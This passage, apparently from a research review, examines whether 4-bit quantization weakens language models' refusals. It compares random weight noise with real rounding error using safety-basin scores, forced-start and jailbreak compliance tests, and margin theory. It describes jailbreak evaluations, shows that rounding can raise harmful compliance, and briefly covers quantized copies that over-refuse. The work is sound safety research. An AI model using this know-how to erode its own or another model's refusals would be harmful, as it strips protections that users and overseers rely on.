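A direct test would take little compute. Based on Liu and colleagues' timings, ten steps of ordinary backpropagation at noisy weights would take roughly two minutes, slightly less than their ten zeroth-order steps, but would need more memory. Each step would also use the full gradient at the noisy weights, so it could move the model much further in a useful direction.

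The evaluation would need to be larger than theirs. Reliably detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 9.0 to 6.7 per cent would take about 2,100 requests per model, assuming independent replies. The study would also need several training runs and several quantized copies of each, because near-identical models gave between 27 and 41 harmful replies out of 300 after Liu and colleagues quantized them. With only one copy of each model, even a very large set of requests could not separate the effect of noise from chance variation due to rounding.

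## Random noise and real rounding error compared in the same models

Noise training relies on the assumption that real rounding error affects refusal in much the same way as random noise of the same size. Researchers can test this without any training by adding random noise to one copy of a released model and real rounding error to another, then comparing what the copies refuse. Work on random noise alone appeared in 2024, and matched comparisons for refusal followed in 2026.

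### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how refusal changes as a model's weights move in a random direction. They drew a random number for every weight and rescaled each layer's numbers to the same length as the layer's own weights, which gave a direction d. They then recorded the attack success rate S at a series of distances α:

f(α) = S(θ + α · d).

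The rescaling makes α a relative size, so at α = 0.1 the change to each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights. At each value of α, the model responded to 80 plainly harmful requests, and a phrase search counted the refusals.

All four models that Peng and colleagues tested (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B) refused as reliably as before up to some distance from their original weights, then lost their refusals almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals hold steady the safety basin. General ability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually from there. Larger models had wider basins.

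They summarize a basin in one number, the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = E[100 − S(α)], with α drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5.

If a model refuses everything up to α = 0.2 in either direction and nothing beyond, it scores 100 over 40 per cent of the range and zero elsewhere, so its VISAGE is 40. The published formula adds the condition S < 100, which could mean that fully unsafe points drop out of the average. The score would then measure the basin's depth but not its width.

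Llama 3 had the highest VISAGE, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. The unperturbed models complied with only 0.19 to 2.5 per cent of 520 harmful requests, and Llama 2, not Llama 3, had the lowest rate, so VISAGE captures something an ordinary refusal test does not. Peng and colleagues propose using it to predict how well refusals will survive later fine-tuning.

VISAGE is less useful for predicting the effects of quantization. Kaya measured 4-bit rounding error at about 9 per cent of the length of the weights, or α ≈ 0.09. More than four-fifths of the VISAGE range is therefore stronger than 4-bit rounding, and a model could score much higher without becoming more robust to noise of that size. The 80 test requests were also easy. Models that refuse nearly all of them probably do so by wide margins that survive a lot of noise, so the test could miss changes on borderline requests. Most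 importantly, the basin describes random directions, whereas rounding error moves the weights in one particular direction.

Slight random changes to the weights, however, made jailbreak prompts that attackers had tuned to Llama 2 and Vicuna much less effective. Peng and colleagues mention adding noise before each reply as a simple defence, but note that attackers could tune their prompts to several noisy copies of the model at once. Noise may not weaken handwritten jailbreaks, which do not depend on a model's exact weights.

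### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya first looked for a reliable change in refusal at 4 bits in Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, then tested whether random errors of the same size would cause the same change. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data. In each of two settings, Kaya gave the original models and their quantized copies the same prompts. In the forced start, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and recorded whether the model carried on with harmful content. Those tokens came from a copy of the model whose refusal direction Kaya had erased. In the free start, the model wrote its reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts from the beginning. A larger Qwen model judged the replies.

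Individual replies can change even when nothing important about the model has. An 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave reference text almost exactly the same probabilities as the original did, but only 8 per cent of its forced-start replies matched word for word, and the judge's label changed on 9.6 per cent of requests. Labels changed in both directions, so the harmful share rose by only 0.7 percentage points. When the same unquantized model was run twice with random sampling, the labels differed on 15.1 per cent of requests. Kaya therefore ignored individual flips and compared overall rates, using the 8-bit copy to gauge how much those rates move by chance.

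Running the copies in different software can also change their answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this effect in two models that choose one answer from a fixed list. Restarting the server, switching programs or changing the batch size altered up to 0.92 per cent of decisions, while 4-bit quantization altered 3.5 to 5.8 per cent. Software alone is therefore unlikely to explain the largest losses in the audits, although full replies may be more sensitive than single choices. Kaya avoided most of this problem by running nearly all the copies in the same program.

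In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content in 18.0 per cent of replies at 16 bits and 24.2 per cent at 4 bits. The judge labelled the two copies' replies differently on 101 requests, and the 4-bit copy gave the harmful reply on 68 of them. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if rounding had no effect. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed no clear change.

Kaya's own labels, made without knowing which copy wrote each reply, give a rise of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B, but this estimate rests on few replies. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs that the judge had labelled differently and found a net 25 more harmful replies from the 4-bit copy, or 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs that the judge had labelled alike. Half of that sample came from the 393 requests where the judge had labelled both replies harmless, so each of those pairs stands for about 16 requests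 and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from 6.0 to 33.4 points, so the rise is well supported but its size is uncertain.

Llama-3.2-3B gave the opposite result. Its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 per cent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 per cent, while its 8-bit copy hardly changed. The 4-bit copy also refused 15.2 per cent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5 per cent, so it was not better at recognizing harm. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) also found mixed effects on over-refusal, which 4-bit rounding raised by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and cut by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

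The small preliminary test of Qwen3-4B was misleading. On its 200 prompts, the model's 4-bit copy complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Copies with the same amount of error

To find out whether the two shifts came from the particular rounding error or only from its size, Kaya built a set of unquantized models with different errors. Let E be the rounding error of a weight matrix W. Adding E to W at 16 bits reproduced both shifts, which shows that they came from the weights and not from the quantized file format. The other copies changed E in one of four ways:

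- The shuffled copies move the errors around within each group of 64 weights, so each group keeps the same errors in different places.
- The Gaussian copies replace E with random noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix has the same total error as before.
- The mirrored copy uses W − E, which reverses every error.
- The scaled copies use W + ½E and W + 2E.

The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies from the original model, in points.

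| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, added at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
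| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The effects of the random errors averaged close to zero, while the real error had a clear effect that grew almost in proportion to its size. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated effect in both models. Neither reversed effect is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the effect of the real error. Kaya concludes that refusal at 4 bits depends on the specific rounding error, and that random error of the same size does not predict it.

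### Is the real error unlike a random draw?

Kaya's experiment shows that a fixed error has a fixed effect, but it is weaker evidence that rounding error, as a kind, is more damaging than noise. The effect was proportional to the error and reversed with its sign. First-order theory predicts this for any small, fixed change of the weights, because the shift in a refusal margin is roughly e · ∇m. If Kaya had mirrored one of the Gaussian errors, its effect should have reversed as well.

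The six random draws allow a rough check of whether real rounding error has a different effect from random noise. For Llama-3.2-3B, the draws' effects have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the real error's effect lies 1.8 standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation is 2.1 points and the distance is 2.8 standard deviations. With only six draws, and assuming a normal distribution, a seventh would fall within 2.8 standard deviations of the average 95 per cent of the time. The effect of Llama's rounding error could easily have come from a random draw, and Qwen's is borderline. Kaya's published intervals leave out the variation between draws, because they measure uncertainty over prompts and treat the six draws as fixed.

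The comparison also has a selection effect, because Kaya ran the full set of controls only in the two of six model and setting combinations where the real error had caused a clear shift. Even if rounding errors behaved like random draws, the two largest of six shifts would tend to be larger than those from new random draws. Testing Llama on new prompts guards against a lucky choice of prompts, but it does not correct for this selection effect.

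Some of the structure of rounding may matter. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled errors lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points, nearly half the effect of the real error, while the Gaussian errors raised it by 2.5 points. Shuffling preserves the size and the average of the errors in each group, whereas Gaussian noise matched by row preserves neither. Noise scaled to each group might therefore imitate rounding better than noise scaled to each row. But there were only three draws of each kind, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no such difference.

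### Refusal moves before perplexity does

The scaled copies show why ordinary quality checks miss these changes. In Llama-3.2-3B, half the real error reduced compliance by 5.8 points but raised the loss on ordinary replies by only 0.005 per token, equivalent to a rise in perplexity of about 0.5 per cent. The full error raised that loss by 0.038 and twice the error raised it by 0.224. In Qwen2.5-3B, half, full and twice the error raised the loss by 0.033, 0.144 and 0.855.

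Each doubling of the error therefore multiplied the loss by between four and eight, while the effect on refusal roughly doubled. The Taylor expansion explains the difference. Kaya measured the loss on the original model's own replies, where that model is close to a minimum, so the slope term is nearly zero and the loss grows at least with the square of the error. A refusal margin is not at a minimum, so the slope term dominates and the margin shifts in proportion to the error. Small errors can change refusal noticeably while barely reducing language ability.

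Kaya also tested whether the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified could explain the changes in compliance. The 4-bit error moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations away from refusal and Llama-3.2-3B's slightly towards it, consistent with the models' behaviour, and the mirrored errors moved them the other way. However, one Gaussian copy of Qwen moved its activations nearly as far as the real error did without making the model much more compliant. Doubling Llama's error produced the largest fall in compliance but moved its activations away from refusal. A developer could not use this measurement to predict which copies will behave differently.

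### Other quantizers

If each quantizer's rounding error behaves like a separate draw of random noise, different quantizers should affect the same model differently, and Kaya found that they did. The table gives the shifts in points. MXFP4 is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values.

| 4-bit format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
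| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M had no clear effect on either model's overall rate of harmful replies, although it changed the judge's label on 15.8 per cent of Qwen's replies and 11.5 per cent of Llama's. Round-to-nearest in groups of 32 also takes 5 bits per weight, but it raised Qwen's rate by 4.1 percentage points, so Q4_K_M's extra bits do not explain why it had no clear effect on Qwen.

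Kaya measured how closely each quantizer's error resembles the round-to-nearest error, using the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For GPTQ on Llama the cosine was 0.32. If compliance responded only to the part of the error that the two quantizers share, GPTQ should have lowered compliance by about 3 to 4 points, but it lowered it by 5.2. For MXFP4 the cosine was 0.07, so the same calculation predicts a fall of less than one point, but compliance fell by 16.0. Either MXFP4's error also happened to be in a direction that strongly reduces compliance, or Llama tends to refuse more jailbreaks under several kinds of rounding. The results for AWQ and Q4_K_M count against the second explanation.

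These results extend the audits, which compared finished builds without controlling for the size of the error. They also strengthen the earlier objection that fake quantization ties training to one quantizer's error.

### Shrinking margins and underestimated flips

*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026), a NeurIPS workshop paper, compared evenly spread weight noise with real 4-bit rounding error. According to Kaya, the paper measured the margin on the first token of the reply, and predictions based on the noise gave fewer flips than rounding caused. The refusals that broke were those that had the smallest margins in the original model.

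A shared shift would produce this pattern. In the earlier margin example, an error that lowered every margin together flipped many more refusals than noise with the same spread. The result is harder to explain if a rounding error is only an ordinary random draw, because such draws should cause fewer flips than average about as often as more. It is therefore some evidence against the less worrying reading of Kaya's controls.

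Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that rounding shrinks margins. According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, their rule is

m′ ≈ c · m + b,

where m is the margin before quantization, m′ is the margin afterwards, and c is usually below one. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that the fitted rule predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point.

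Shrinking a decision's margin makes it easier for other changes to flip the decision, although shrinkage alone cannot flip it, since a positive margin multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 flips 2.3 per cent of decisions when the margin is 2, and 5.5 per cent when the margin has shrunk to 1.6.

Shrinkage is compatible with the idea that quantization adds random noise, although Kaya presents it as an alternative. Strong weight noise also makes a model less certain, and if the noise destroys what the model learned, there is no reason to expect a margin to stay large. The missing comparison is between the value of c for rounding and its value for random noise of the same size. If the values match, noise training already prepares a model for shrinkage.

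*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the rule on an encoder, a model that reads a text and picks one option in a single pass. At 4 bits, the margins did not shrink proportionally (the fitted slope c was 1.01), but the average margin fell by 0.43, and individual margins scattered around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 1.30. Some of that fall may come from noise alone, because the margin compares the original choice with its best rival, and random changes tend to raise the best of several rivals. If two rivals start level and each receives independent noise of standard deviation 1, the higher of the two ends up 0.56 above the starting level on average. A shift measured among many options is therefore weaker evidence of a directed error than it appears.

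The noise formula's accuracy also depends on the type of model. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Gaussian noise predicted too many flips for reward models that output a single score, so it is a cautious estimate there. For models that act as judges, it predicted too few in two of six settings. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge and its weights rounded to the nearest 4-bit value, the formula predicted that 23.6 per cent of decisions would flip, and 37.6 per cent did. Some of those decisions had margins of three to five noise units, where the formula predicts almost no flips. A chat model deciding whether to refuse probably resembles a judge more than a reward model, since its decision also depends on which words it is more likely to produce.

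### What this means for noise training

Random noise is a poor test of whether a given quantized copy will keep its refusals. Across Kaya's six noisy copies of Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies rose by an average of 0.4 points, while the 4-bit copy gave 6.2 points more. The spread between the noisy copies is more useful than their average because it shows how large a shift one fixed error of that size can cause. But six copies are too few to estimate the spread precisely. Llama's standard deviation of 5.0 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 3 to 12.

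Weight noise can raise the smoothed loss even if it doesn't change the average rate of harmful compliance, because margin shifts that cancel out across draws still raise the loss. Training under noise can therefore lower this loss by making margins less sensitive to the noise.

As the earlier margin example showed, this protects against rounding only if training also makes the model less sensitive to the particular rounding error. Training is likely to do this if the error is an unusually large draw of random noise, which Kaya's controls leave possible. It is less likely to if rounding systematically pushes against refusal, as Razan and Shivam's underestimated flips may indicate. The present evidence is not enough to tell which is true, and the answer could differ between round-to-nearest and the calibrated quantizers.

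Wider margins are a safer choice because they help against random error, a shared shift and proportional shrinkage. The evidence is fairly consistent that a model's least confident decisions are the first to change. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, across six kinds of compression, 23.4 per cent of the least confident fifth of decisions changed, compared with 2.6 per cent of the most confident fifth. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, studied biased answers in 50 quantized models and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. They also altered the models' uncertainty through preference training and concluded that uncertainty causes the changes. Their study concerns bias rather than refusal, but it comes closest to demonstrating that training can protect a decision by making the model more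 confident in it.

Kaya's results are consistent with this. When Qwen3-4B opened its own replies to the 562 plainly harmful requests, it complied with 0.4 per cent at 16 bits and 0.5 per cent at 4 bits. The large shifts appeared under forced starts and jailbreaks, where the original model was already close to the boundary. Ordinary refusal training also widens margins, however, so this supports training refusal firmly and only partly supports using noise. *QuantiBias* derives a minimum number of bits for each behaviour from that behaviour's margin. The calculation treats the error as random, so it would understate the bits needed when an error lowers many margins together.

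The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B became too cautious, and widening margins only on the refusing side would not have helped with that. This is another reason to also compute the loss under noise on harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones.

Kaya's random draws also strengthen the suspicion that the small gain Liu and colleagues reported came from chance differences in rounding. Single random errors moved Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by up to 7 points, about three times that gain, although Liu and colleagues used different models and prompts.

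None of the models in these comparisons had been trained under noise, so applying the results to noise training remains an inference. Kaya's method could test it directly by adding the same saved errors, at several strengths, to two copies of a model, one trained with noise and one without. Using the same errors keeps chance differences in rounding from affecting the comparison. For Qwen2.5-3B, each unit of the real error raised harmful replies by 4.6 points. If noise training halved the model's sensitivity, that increase should fall to about 2.3 points, a difference that 562 requests would be just enough to detect. Repeating the test with several random errors and several quantizers' errors would show whether the protection is general or limited to the kind of error used in training.
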